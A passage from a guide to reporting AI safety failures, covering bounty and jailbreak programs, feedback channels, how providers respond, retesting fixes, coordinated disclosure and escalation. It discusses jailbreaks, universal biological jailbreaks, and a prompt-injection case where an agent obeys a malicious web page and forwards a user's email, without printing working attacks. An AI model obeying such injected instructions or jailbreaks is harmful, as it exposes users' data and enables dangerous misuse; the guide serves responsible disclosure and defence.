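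The programs' greatest weakness is what they reward. A researcher can earn $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak and probably nothing for showing that a chatbot fails suicidal users. The difference makes some sense, because a biological weapon could kill many people and a company can define the test precisely. But researchers who depend on rewards will tend to look for the failures that pay, and finding the ones that harm ordinary users will depend more on volunteers. A small fund that paid for reports of these failures based on the quality of the evidence, without requiring a specific fix, would help correct the imbalance.

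### The price of confidentiality

Jailbreak programs require much more secrecy than public bounties. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 round made all prompts, outputs, findings and communications confidential. Participants in Anthropic's Model Safety program may say that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without the company's permission, they may not reveal jailbreaks, even resolved ones, or details of the classifiers, the questions or the models they tested.

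Anthropic says the reason is to protect the program's confidentiality. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because the questions could point a malicious user toward dangerous subjects, and a jailbreak that Anthropic has blocked may still work on another company's model.

That last danger is also an argument against such a broad ban. If a participant discovers that their jailbreak works on a competitor's model, the competitor needs to know, but Anthropic's terms, as worded, would prevent the participant from telling it without permission. Anthropic's public security bounty leaves researchers free to warn others. The company could add the same exception to its jailbreak program for private reports to affected providers. It could also let participants say, after a fix, that they found a universal jailbreak and when Anthropic resolved it, since this wouldn't reveal the method.

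Outside testers have published findings about biological safeguards under other arrangements. SecureBio, a biological-risk organization, received pre-release access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate biological classifiers. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI later supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio published its account on 2 December, about two weeks after the model's release.

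This assessment shows that the public can learn about a weakness in a biological safeguard, and about the response to it, without receiving a working jailbreak. An organization with privileged access carried it out, so it isn't evidence that a company could safely let every bounty participant publish.

Someone who already has a jailbreak should ask in writing, before signing, whether the agreement would cover their earlier work, because publication terms are much harder to negotiate afterward. A doctoral student who needs to publish might reasonably give up a possible reward and report the finding outside the program, where they can try to agree on a publication date with the provider.

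## Support and feedback channels, and how they compare with bounties

Most failures that ordinary users notice, including the missing crisis help, belong in a channel that doesn't pay for reports. Depending on the provider, this may be a feedback button under the answer, a support desk, a form for reporting content, or a mailbox or form for safety problems. Different staff read each one and can change different things, so a good report sent to the wrong channel may achieve nothing.

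None of these channels is an emergency service. If a real person is in danger, contacting emergency services or a crisis line comes before reporting to the provider.

### The feedback button

To report an answer in ChatGPT, a user taps the thumbs-down under it, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help page on reporting content. Choosing that label is useful because a thumbs-down alone could also mean that the answer was dull. Claude has a similar button. *Reporting Mechanism for Harmful Outputs*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, lists it as a way to report harmful, biased or inaccurate answers.

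Google relies on the feedback button the most and wants people to use it even for jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

The button identifies the exact answer, so the reporter doesn't have to copy harmful text. But a comment box is poorly suited to the results of 40 test conversations, and OpenAI doesn't promise a case number or a reply on its help page. The button also exists only in the app, so reporters can't use it for a failure they found through the API.

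In a larger test, the researcher can use the feedback button on one clear failure and send the full report separately. A comment such as "Example from a 40-conversation test, full report sent 6 November" helps staff connect the two. The feedback may include the rest of the conversation, so the researcher should check it for other people's personal details before submitting.

### The support desk

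Under its rules for contacting support as of 1 December 2026, OpenAI welcomes good-faith reports of vulnerabilities or harmful content but forbids using support to direct people or systems to bypass security controls. A jailbreak pasted into a support chat could look like an attempt to do this, especially if software reads the message before a person does. It is safer to describe the failure in plain words and ask where to send the prompt.

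Support is most useful for problems with the reporter's own account and for finding out which team takes a report. Suspensions at OpenAI are an exception, because OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (updated 4 May 2026) lists trustandsafety@openai.com as an address for appeals.

### Content-report forms

OpenAI has a form for reporting conversations, shared links, forum posts and GPTs (user-built custom versions of ChatGPT) that may break its terms or the law. It also points users in the European Union to a form for illegal content. Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* describes a "report" button on shared conversations and a form for content that violates its usage policy or local law.

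These forms come from content moderation, in which a company decides what to do about something a user has posted. OpenAI lists actions such as warning a user, closing an account, stopping a chat from being shared and hiding a GPT, none of which changes how the model answers. According to the help page, a Model Quality team may also review reports and apply filters, but the stated aim is to stop ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. The form is therefore better suited to reporting a dangerous public GPT than a weakness in the model itself.

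A tester who reports their own conversation also runs a small risk of looking like the offender, because they typed the prompts. The report should begin by saying that the conversation was a test with a fictional user.

OpenAI aims to review user reports "as quickly as possible", but sets no deadline, and will tell the reporter about any enforcement "as appropriate". According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers handling European notices that year could act on a report under a different category from the one the reporter had chosen. If the content broke neither the law nor OpenAI's terms, they closed the report without further action. A report of missing crisis help could easily be closed this way, because no user has broken a rule.

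### Anthropic's two safety addresses

Anthropic accepts safety reports by email, but its pages disagree about the address.

| Date | Page | Address for safety issues and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2024 | Disclosure program on HackerOne | usersafety@anthropic.com |
| 25 October 2024 | Disclosure program on HackerOne | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com |
| 14 February 2025 | Disclosure policy on Anthropic's website | usersafety@anthropic.com |
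| 14 February 2025 | Disclosure program on HackerOne | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com |
| 7 May 2026 | Bug bounty on HackerOne | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com |
| 23 July 2026 | Transparency Hub on Anthropic's website | usersafety@anthropic.com |

Anthropic changed the address on HackerOne in October 2024. On 14 February 2025, it published revised versions of the policy on HackerOne and its own website with different addresses, so the split isn't just the result of an outdated page. The website's version was still online in June 2026, a month after Anthropic's new bounty rules repeated the HackerOne address.

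The better main address is usersafety@anthropic.com. The most recent dated statement, on Anthropic's Transparency Hub, lists it for users of the company's services generally. But Anthropic hasn't publicly withdrawn the other address, so it's best to send a jailbreak report to both in the same email. Staff at either address can then see that the other has a copy.

Anthropic takes comments on its severity scale and cyber safeguards at cyber-safeguards@anthropic.com. Questions about whether a test is allowed go to disclosure@anthropic.com under the 2025 policy and to bugbounty@anthropic.com under the 2026 bounty rules.

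Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) describes a dedicated public form for reporting universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. The page, dated 16 March, mentions no reward, application or confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also wants reports of safeguards that interfere with legitimate use, and takes these through its safety mailbox.

### Whether Anthropic's three-day promise covers safety reports

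In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to "acknowledge your submission within three (3) business days". This probably doesn't cover an emailed jailbreak, although the word "submission" alone could include one. The promise appears in a list of what people can expect after reporting a "potential vulnerability", the instructions for submitting a report concern security vulnerabilities, and the policy excludes adversarial testing and content issues from the vulnerabilities it covers. The bounty rules of May 2026 use almost the same wording.

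Anthropic says more broadly that it will take all good-faith reports seriously, but this commitment sets no deadline. The policy doesn't make clear whether its three-business-day deadline for replies covers safety reports, so a person who emails one can hope for a reply in that time but can't assume that a longer wait breaks the policy. Anthropic could clarify this by adding "including safety reports" to the policy or by saying that the deadline doesn't apply to them.

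### OpenAI's model-behavior form and the other providers

OpenAI's instructions for reporting model failures are also scattered. In its policy on CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and encourages people to report them through "dedicated channels". In a July 2024 copy of its Bugcrowd rules, OpenAI directs people to a model-behavior feedback form, which is separate from the content-report form on its help page.

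The model-behavior form is the better match, by name and purpose, for reporting a weakness in the model. Since the copy is old, the reporter should follow the link in the current Bugcrowd rules. If that form is gone, the content-report form is the next choice.

None of these addresses applies to Microsoft, Meta or xAI, so anyone reporting a failure to those companies has to find the current route on the product's help page. Meta's bounty programs are unlikely to accept a report of a harmful answer. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes them as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data.

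If a help page gives no safety contact, the company's security.txt file may help. Many companies publish this short text file on their websites to tell researchers where to report vulnerabilities. The people who read messages sent to that contact may not handle safety failures, so a message should ask only where to send a safety report. The file may also give an encryption key. OpenAI's file listed one in April 2025, but Anthropic's did not as of June 2026.

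### Evidence on how providers respond

Very little public evidence shows how well these channels work. Studies have mostly counted disclosure policies, which are easier to collect than replies, but whether a company has a policy does not show whether it answers reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, by Piao, Li and Woods, examined 264 companies from a list by the research firm Gartner. Of these, 36% (about 95) had no established disclosure policy, and only 18% (about 48) mentioned AI risks. Policies most consistently accepted reports about data access, authorization and model extraction (copying a model by querying it), and often excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations.

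The most useful test of replies comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports of harmful content*, researchers set up a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September 2025 they held two conversations with GPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers individually through OpenAI's content form, then monitored the girl's inbox for two weeks.

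OpenAI sent one reply, seven days after the reports. It didn't identify the report it was answering, address the harmful answers or explain what would happen next.

The result shows that users can't count on a reply to each report, but it doesn't give a reliable reply rate. All 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned only two conversations. OpenAI may have treated them as a single case and answered once, which would also explain why the reply named no particular report. The test measured only replies, and CCDH didn't report whether anyone at OpenAI had passed the reported answers to the people who train the model. It also covered only the content form, so it doesn't show how well the thumbs-down button or the model-behavior form works.

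European law gives such reporters a stronger claim to a reply than OpenAI's own wording does. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to confirm receipt of a notice of illegal content, if the notice includes contact details, and to tell the sender their decision. But harmful advice is not always illegal, and the law is aimed more at users' posts than at text the service generates itself. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reports that further DSA duties will apply to OpenAI from January 2027.

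OpenAI publishes figures on European notices, including how long it took to act, but they are easy to misread. OpenAI explains in its cover letter that the median time for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many reports each received. If three subcategories had medians of 2, 4 and 100 hours, the published figure would be 4 hours, even if the slowest had 1,000 reports and the others had 10 each. The time OpenAI took to act is also different from the time it took to reply.

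Complaints from individual reporters are weaker evidence. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a user complains that people who send detailed reports through the model-behavior form probably won't hear back. The user suggests standard replies, such as one saying that someone else has already flagged the issue. Sending such a reply would take OpenAI little effort, and the reporter could then stop sending reminders.

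An unsigned article by ClawdBytes (2026) describes a longer silence at Anthropic. A researcher who uses the name Malinor claims to have reported on 17 February 2026 that Claude could generate prohibited content, and to have received nothing from modelbugbounty@anthropic.com in 94 days. According to the article, a member of Anthropic's Safeguards team replied twice on 27 February, classing the report as feedback in one reply and forwarding it to a security team in the other. The article's summary says that both replies dismissed the report, which doesn't match its account of the forwarding. The article also offers no independent check of the flaw or the correspondence. It is reason enough to use both addresses, but not to draw a conclusion about how Anthropic usually behaves.

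The better-documented cases of companies acting on reports involve privileged partners. OpenAI worked with the UK's AI Security Institute from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which OpenAI triaged. Some led to product fixes and others to enforcement of OpenAI's policies. This shows that OpenAI can act on reports about safeguards when it has staff in place and direct contact with the testers, neither of which is available to a member of the public who fills in a form.

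The results of bounties are better documented than those of feedback channels. Infosecurity Magazine reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, or roughly 12 a month. There is no comparable count of how many safety reports sent through the feedback button or the model-behavior form led to a change. Providers could publish the number of reports they received, answered and acted on each quarter without revealing anything dangerous.

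### Bounties and unpaid channels side by side

The table compares the usual terms. Individual programs differ, and the reporter should read the current rules before sending anything.

| | Public bounty | Private jailbreak program | Safety mailbox or model-behavior form | Feedback button, support desk or content form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Flaws in code, and some hijacked agents | Jailbreaks on subjects the provider chooses | Most safety failures, including narrow jailbreaks | Single answers, shared content or account problems |
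| Admission | Open to anyone who accepts the rules | Usually by application or invitation | Open | Open, though the button requires the app |
| Payment | For valid findings in scope | For successful jailbreaks that meet the program's criteria | None promised | None |
| Acknowledgment | Three business days at Anthropic | Depends on the program | No clear deadline | No deadline at OpenAI |
| Tracking | A numbered case on the platform | A numbered case, if the program uses a platform | The reporter's own email thread or copy of the form | Often little beyond a confirmation, if one arrives |
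| Confidentiality | Publication usually needs the provider's agreement | A nondisclosure agreement | Usually nothing to sign, but the provider may ask for time | Usually nothing to sign |
| Legal cover | Safe harbor for research within the rules | Permission for the agreed tests | Unclear at Anthropic; OpenAI's Bugcrowd rules cover model research | Using the channel gives no permission to test |
| Harmful evidence | Suitable if the rules ask for it, but platform staff may see it | Most suitable, because the provider has planned for it | Describe it first and ask how to send it | The button can point to an answer; don't paste harmful text into the others |

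A researcher's legal protection depends on the provider's rules for testing, whichever channel they use to report. Submitting a finding through a bounty form doesn't protect a test that the bounty prohibited, and a researcher whom the provider's policy already protects can report by email without losing that protection.

Unpaid channels have a wider scope than bounties and usually leave the reporter freer to discuss the failure. An email to a safety team normally doesn't involve a nondisclosure agreement, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain can indefinitely stop researchers from warning governments or other developers. But the reporter gets no reward and has little to cite if nobody answers.

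A bounty is the better choice for a finding that clearly fits its scope, if the reporter can accept the publication terms. For anything else, a safety mailbox or model-behavior form is better than presenting the finding as a vulnerability. Analysts will probably close a mislabeled report and may not forward it to the team that could have used it.

### Where to send five sample failures

The crisis-help report should go to the people responsible for the model's behavior, because correcting the failure requires a change to the model or its safeguards. OpenAI takes these reports through its model-behavior form, and a thumbs-down on one of the 14 failed replies lets staff find a real example. Anthropic takes them at usersafety@anthropic.com. Google takes them through the feedback button, so the comment has to contain the essentials, including the failure rates in long and short conversations.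 An ordinary user who saw the failure once can just use the feedback button.

The major bounties would probably reject a narrow jailbreak, such as one that makes a model write a single kind of scam email it normally refuses to write, and applying to a private program would waste everyone's time. The right route is OpenAI's model-behavior form, one email to both of Anthropic's addresses, or Google's feedback button. The exception is a jailbreak that gets hacking help from Fable 5, which belongs in Anthropic's HackerOne program.

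Someone who finds a universal biological jailbreak should tell the provider quickly and let as few people as possible see the method. Reporters already in Anthropic's or OpenAI's private program should use it. Others can send the jailbreak to Anthropic through its public form without waiting to be admitted to the program. For OpenAI, they can apply to the Bio Bounty and meanwhile write to the security contact, saying they have a universal biological jailbreak and asking for a secure way to send it. They can send Google the same kind of message, since its feedback box is a poor place for such a prompt. The first message to OpenAI or Google should not include the prompt or the model's answers, and reporters should not send either to a support desk.

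If an agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and forwards its user's email, it has exposed private data to an outsider, so the report belongs with a team that handles attacks. At OpenAI that is the Safety Bug Bounty, and at Google it is the AI reward program. At Anthropic, the public bounty is the right channel if the cause was a flaw in code or permissions. If Claude followed the instruction and no permission failed, Anthropic's safety mailbox is the better choice. If an attack on an OpenAI agent works too unreliably to qualify for the bounty, it can be reported through the model-behavior form.

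Reports of exposed user data, such as another customer's chats appearing in the app, should go immediately to the provider's security team, not through the feedback button, where they could sit among complaints about bad answers. OpenAI refers reporters to its coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, and Anthropic takes these reports through its HackerOne form. The reporter should start from Anthropic's current disclosure policy, because the March 2026 page for its Anthropic Model Safety program links to a different HackerOne form. The reporter should describe the kind of data without copying it, and state whether it appeared in the app itself or only in generated text, since a chatbot can invent a plausible name and address.

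### Using two routes without sending duplicates

Two reports are justified when two teams each have something to fix. Suppose an assistant forwards email because the model followed instructions on a web page and the app didn't ask the user to confirm. The security team can fix the confirmation step, and the model's developers can train it to ignore such instructions. The same applies when a shop's chatbot and its underlying model both give dangerous advice, because the shop controls the chatbot's instructions and the provider controls the model.

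Using a second channel also makes sense if the first produces no reply and the failure could soon cause serious harm. For the crisis-help failure, a reporter who has had no acknowledgment after a week could reasonably contact support to ask whether the safety report has arrived. Going to someone outside the company is a separate decision with its own risks.

Duplicates have costs for the reporter as well as for staff. OpenAI may combine related support requests or limit traffic that disrupts the service, and it names duplicate cases as an example of disruption. Anthropic may stop processing notices from someone who often sends clearly unfounded ones, though it promises a warning first. A few habits prevent most of these problems:

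- Write one full report for each failure, not one for each bad answer. The crisis-help report should describe all 14 failed runs together.
- Choose a main route and send the full report there. Any message to a second team should be short, give the first report's case number or sending date, and say what that team is being asked to do.
- Add new results to the existing case or email thread. A new submission makes staff work out whether the failure is new.
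- If a finding might earn a bounty, file it there first, because an earlier email to the safety mailbox may not count as the first report.
- Keep a log of when and where each message went, with a copy of the text. Web forms don't always send one, and without it the reporter can't show what the provider knew or when.

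## After the report: replies, other affected providers and publication

After sending a report, the researcher can propose dates, ask precise questions and check the answers, but can't control what the provider does. In the crisis-help example, the researcher sends the report to the provider of the fictional ExampleChat on 6 November 2026. If all goes well, the provider acknowledges the report, asks a few questions, accepts that the failure is real, changes the system and lets the researcher test the change.

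### Acknowledgment, questions and a decision

An automatic reply shows only that the message arrived. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. A reporter should treat a report as unacknowledged until a person replies.

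Only some providers promise to reply by a certain date. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found commitments on response times in 65% of disclosure policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't. Some vendors set a limit, such as 90 days, while others promise only to reply as soon as possible.

Questions from an analyst usually mean that someone is trying to reproduce the failure. The reporter should answer in the same thread and keep the original results separate from those of any later tests. If the analyst asks for another test, the reporter should get written permission before running it.

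A provider gives a useful decision when it tells the reporter whether it accepts the finding, what it will change and when. In its 2025 disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to confirm valid vulnerabilities to the people who reported them, to help them publish safely and on time, and to use its best efforts to confirm its plan for a remedy "within an established timeline". In its May 2026 bounty rules, Anthropic kept only the first of these promises, so a participant should ask for a repair date and a publication date in writing.

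### Answering a rejection

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors give in their policies for excluding AI problems. Eight vendors cited too little demonstrable impact, seven cited expected model behavior, five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said a patch was impossible. Vendors wrote these reasons into their policies in advance, so the counts don't show how often analysts reject actual reports on the same grounds.

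"Not reproducible" is a fair answer if the analyst followed the steps and made enough attempts. In the crisis-help example, three attempts with the long script would almost always reproduce the failure at least once, so an analyst who never sees it probably used a shorter conversation or a different version. The reporter should ask how many attempts the analyst made, with which script and on which version, and promptly rerun some conversations. If the reporter can't reproduce the failure either, they should record that it is no longer reproducible as of that date, not that it is fixed, because an unrelated change may have hidden it.

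A provider that calls the failure "known" may have received an earlier report. An earlier report is a fair reason to close the new one as a duplicate and refuse payment, but users are still at risk. The reporter can ask when the first report arrived, when the provider expects to make a change, and whether it will tell them when the original case closes. If the provider has already had three months to respond, the second reporter needn't agree to a full new embargo.

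Providers often reject safety reports as "out of scope," which means the program won't handle or pay for the report, though the failure may still need fixing. In the policies that Piao and colleagues studied, only 3 of 11 mentions of jailbreaks and 10 of 22 mentions of harmful or insecure output placed them in scope. If the reporter chose the wrong form, the rejection is fair, and the best reply is to ask which team takes such reports and whether the analyst can forward this one. New evidence of harm is also a good reason to write back, because some vendors make exceptions for demonstrable harm.

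A provider can fairly reply that a behavior is intended if it has openly accepted the trade-off, for example by letting a writing assistant produce threats for a fictional villain, but not if the behavior contradicts its own rules. ExampleChat's provider could hardly call missing crisis help intended when its safety page promises that help. If a provider insists the behavior is intended, no fix is coming, so it loses its main argument for an embargo. The reporter can then propose a publication date but should still keep a dangerous prompt private.

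If a reporter and a provider can't agree, there is rarely anyone to decide between them. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) proposed a formal adjudication process for reported flaws in machine learning models, to balance the interests of vendors and the wider community. An independent panel played a similar role at DEF CON 32, but no major provider is known to let an outside panel overrule its triage team. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release, finds that companies listen but dispute severity and set their own timetables for fixes.

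### Retesting a claimed fix

When a provider says it has fixed a failure, it may have retrained the model or just blocked one sentence. Before retesting, the reporter should ask which version contains the change and whether that version has reached their country and subscription plan. The retest should use the same script, settings and definition of failure as the original test, with the number of runs set in advance.

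Suppose ExampleChat's provider announces a fix on 8 January 2027, and the researcher then sees no failures in 20 fresh long conversations. There were 14 failures in 20 before, so the chatbot has clearly improved on this script. But the true failure rate may still be above zero. If it is $f$, the chance of seeing no failures in 20 independent runs is $(1-f)^{20}$. The highest rate that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

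$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14%. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. The Wilson interval gave a slightly higher limit of 16% for the same count because it is two-sided, whereas this calculation asks only how high the rate could be. With the invented figure of 1,000 mentions of self-harm a day in long conversations, a 14% failure rate would still leave about 140 people a day without help.

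More runs lower the limit, as the table shows. The last column gives the chance of seeing no failures if the provider changed nothing and the failure still occurred in 5% of runs.

| Runs, all without a failure | Highest true rate at 95% confidence | Chance of this result if the rate is still 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 40 | 7% | 13% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1% | Practically zero |

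Twenty runs are enough to confirm a large improvement in a failure that used to happen 70% of the time. They are nearly useless for a failure that happened 5% of the time, because more than a third of twenty-run retests would show no failures even without a fix.

A retest may also show a partial fix. With 4 failures in 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 8% to 42%. That is better than the original interval, which started at 48%, but many users would still get no help.

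The provider may have trained the model on the script in the report, so the researcher should also try a script the provider hasn't seen, such as the long one about cooking. Side effects are worth checking for too. For example, the chatbot may now recommend a crisis line to everyone who mentions a sad film, and users may learn to ignore the message.

The reply to the provider should give the counts and the date. "No failures in 20 runs on 9 January, so the rate on this script is probably below 14%" is more accurate than "confirmed fixed". The researcher should repeat the test after the next model release, because the improvement may not carry over.

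### Several providers with the same failure

Reporting a shared failure to each company separately, with the results for its own system, takes time. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. Companies that build products on an affected model may also need to know. The reporter usually can't identify them all, so they should ask the model's provider to warn these companies.

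Anthropic's request to keep vulnerabilities confidential doesn't cover flaws in other companies' services, so a reporter can tell Google what Gemini did without mentioning Claude. Getting all the providers to agree on a publication date is harder, because each needs to know that others are involved. The reporter can ask Anthropic for permission to tell the others that it has received a report.

It's best to notify every provider on the same day and propose one embargo date to all of them, so that they have the same time to respond. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on services from most of the leading AI companies. CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first group had 50 days to respond,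 Meta had 38 and X had 17. Giving X 45 days would have delayed publication until 23 May, and the other companies' users would have waited another four weeks for the warning.

DeepSeek is the only one of the seven companies whose statement appears in CERT/CC's notice. It argued that the supposed system prompt in the example was a hallucination, and that the case was a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. That reasonably answers a claim of leaked information, but DeepSeek didn't dispute that the model's safeguards failed. According to the notice's summary, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. Without statements from the other six companies, readers can't tell which of them acted.

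One provider may fix the failure weeks before the others. With ordinary software, releasing a patch early can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new code. A change to a hosted model reveals much less, because outsiders see only that a prompt has stopped working. The first provider should therefore release its fix immediately but keep the method private until the common date. If it wants to announce the fix before then, it can say it has improved a safeguard without saying how the safeguard failed.

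When several providers share a publication date, the slowest one shouldn't decide when the report is published. The reporter can agree to one short extension if a provider explains what remains to be done and when it will finish. If a provider doesn't answer, the others have no reason to wait for it indefinitely. If the embargo has to end early, the reporter should tell all the providers at the same time.

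### Coordination centers and brokers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass on reports. According to Stanford HAI, the center would also serve as a public clearinghouse for known flaws and developers' efforts to address them. In April 2025 the researchers were discussing a pilot with partners.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body with more power. It would check reporters' identities, grade severity by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once under a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would pay the reporter from a fund supplied by the developers and publish how long each model took to fix, which would give companies a reason to act quickly. But a body funded by developers would need strong protection against their influence.

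CERT/CC is the closest existing equivalent. Reports can reach its case-management platform, VINCE, through FLARE-AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's staff review these reports with the university's AI Security Incident Response Team and can issue CVE numbers and public notices. CERT/CC can't force a company to answer, as its 2025 jailbreak case shows. It's most useful for a jailbreak or prompt injection that affects several products, and less obviously suited to a single chatbot that fails to offer crisis help.

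Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, unauthorized access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but only where they concern national security or public safety. The institute found it unclear how members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much they use it. A reporter can ask a member company to share a finding through the agreement, but should still write to the other companies directly.

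0DIN's bounty program offers a commercial route, paying for jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaks of training data. Hall writes that 0DIN tests every new model on release against its whole catalog of jailbreaks, which few individuals could do. But 0DIN also sells security products, including a scanner that tests models against known attacks, so a larger catalog is good for its business. Before submitting a jailbreak, a researcher should ask which providers 0DIN will notify and when, whether its customers will get the method before a fix, and who decides on publication.

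### Choosing a publication date

The best-known disclosure deadline in software security is 90 days, largely because Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, adopted it. CERT/CC has long used a default of 45 days, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, allows 120.

Vendors often use most of the time they get. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, examined 1,417 of the Zero Day Initiative's advisories. For cases that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days each year from 2016 to 2026. These figures leave out cases that vendors never fixed. The medians are close to the initiative's 120-day limit, so the deadline probably influences when vendors finish, but the figures don't show that a shorter one would produce equally good fixes faster.

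Anthropic's request to wait for written notice has no such limit, so a researcher who follows it to the letter can never publish if the notice doesn't come. The request applies to a "discovered vulnerability", so, like the safe harbor, it may not cover a jailbreak report. But a researcher who wants the legal protection would be unwise to ignore the condition attached to it.

A good compromise is to propose a publication date in the first report and ask Anthropic to confirm it or suggest another. Anthropic already has better terms for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit one without a nondisclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing, and report it to other affected companies. Adding a default date, such as 90 days after the report, would remove the remaining uncertainty.

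Some circumstances justify publishing earlier than planned:

- The failure is already hurting people, or attackers are using it. Secrecy then protects users less than a warning would.
- Users can protect themselves once they know. Someone who learns that an assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages can disconnect it from their email.
- The method is already public, so an embargo keeps only the victims uninformed.
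- The provider has refused to make a change or name any date.

Waiting longer to publish is mostly justified when a method is dangerous and users can do nothing about it. If a universal jailbreak gives help with biological weapons, a public warning doesn't let anyone protect themselves, and even a hint may help others find the method. A short extension is also reasonable if the provider is making visible progress or another company has only just learned that it is affected. A product launch or inconvenient timing for the press office is not a good reason to wait.

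The usual argument for an embargo is weak in the case of the crisis-help failure. Attackers gain nothing from learning that a chatbot fails to offer a crisis line, and users and their families could act on the warning immediately. The researcher should still give the provider time to check the result, because a mistaken public claim could drive people away from a service that helps them. Two or three weeks would be enough for that. Waiting the full 90 days, until 4 February 2027, would be hard to justify unless the provider was already working on a specific change.

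### A deadline without a full fix

If nobody can fix a failure completely, a deadline works better as a date by which the provider must report what it has done. By then it should have confirmed or disputed the finding, taken whatever temporary measures are possible and decided what to tell users. If an agent follows instructions on malicious web pages, for example, the provider might require the user's approval before the agent sends email, even though the model stays vulnerable.

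The reporter should retest shortly before the planned publication date and use the result to decide how much to publish. If the failure rate has fallen from 70% to 20%, the publication can give both figures and explain that some risk remains. If nothing has changed, the case for warning the public is stronger, but releasing a dangerous prompt is as risky as before. The reporter can withhold only the prompt and publish the failure, the provider's response and the test dates.

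Few known weaknesses in language models have a complete fix, so keeping failures secret until they are fully fixed would hide most of them. It would also reward providers for not trying to fix them. But a rigid deadline could give attackers a method that still works. Publishing the warning separately from the method usually avoids both problems.

### Escalating after silence

A provider may fail to reply because a spam filter caught the report or the team is overloaded. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a company may also stay silent because acknowledging a report creates a record that could later help people sue it, but they offer no evidence that this explains any particular case. The reporter should assume an ordinary mistake at first and leave time between steps, unless people are in immediate danger. Anyone who has signed a nondisclosure agreement needs to check whether it allows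 each step.

1. Try a second channel at the same company. In California, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a way for people to communicate with them whenever they release a new one. That contact is worth trying if the usual addresses fail.

2. Ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help after two or three weeks. A company may take a message from a coordinator more seriously than one from a stranger, and the coordinator may know whom to call.

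3. Contact a regulator if the failure may break a law or threaten public safety. The reporter can't control what happens after that. Amazon's report on Fable 5 led the United States government to restrict the model within a day.

4. File a report with the AI Incident Database if the failure has harmed someone. Journalists, users and researchers can all submit cases, and editors review each one. The 20 failed or successful conversations in a laboratory test aren't an incident in the database's usual sense, but a real user's experience may be. Since the database is public, filing a report there is a form of publication.

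5. Approach a journalist, or publish independently. The journalist needs the counts, the limits of the test and a record of the messages to the company, but not a working jailbreak. The reporter should tell the provider the publication date and invite a response.

A reporter can give the company final notice by writing, "I plan to publish a summary on 4 February and will include your reply." But writing "Pay me or I'll publish" is a threat and may be a crime.

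### Official bodies that accept outside reports

California has accepted reports from the public under SB 53 since the law took effect in 2026. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a portal where members of the public and developers can confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to the office. Reporters give the date, briefly describe the event, explain why it qualifies, and say whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

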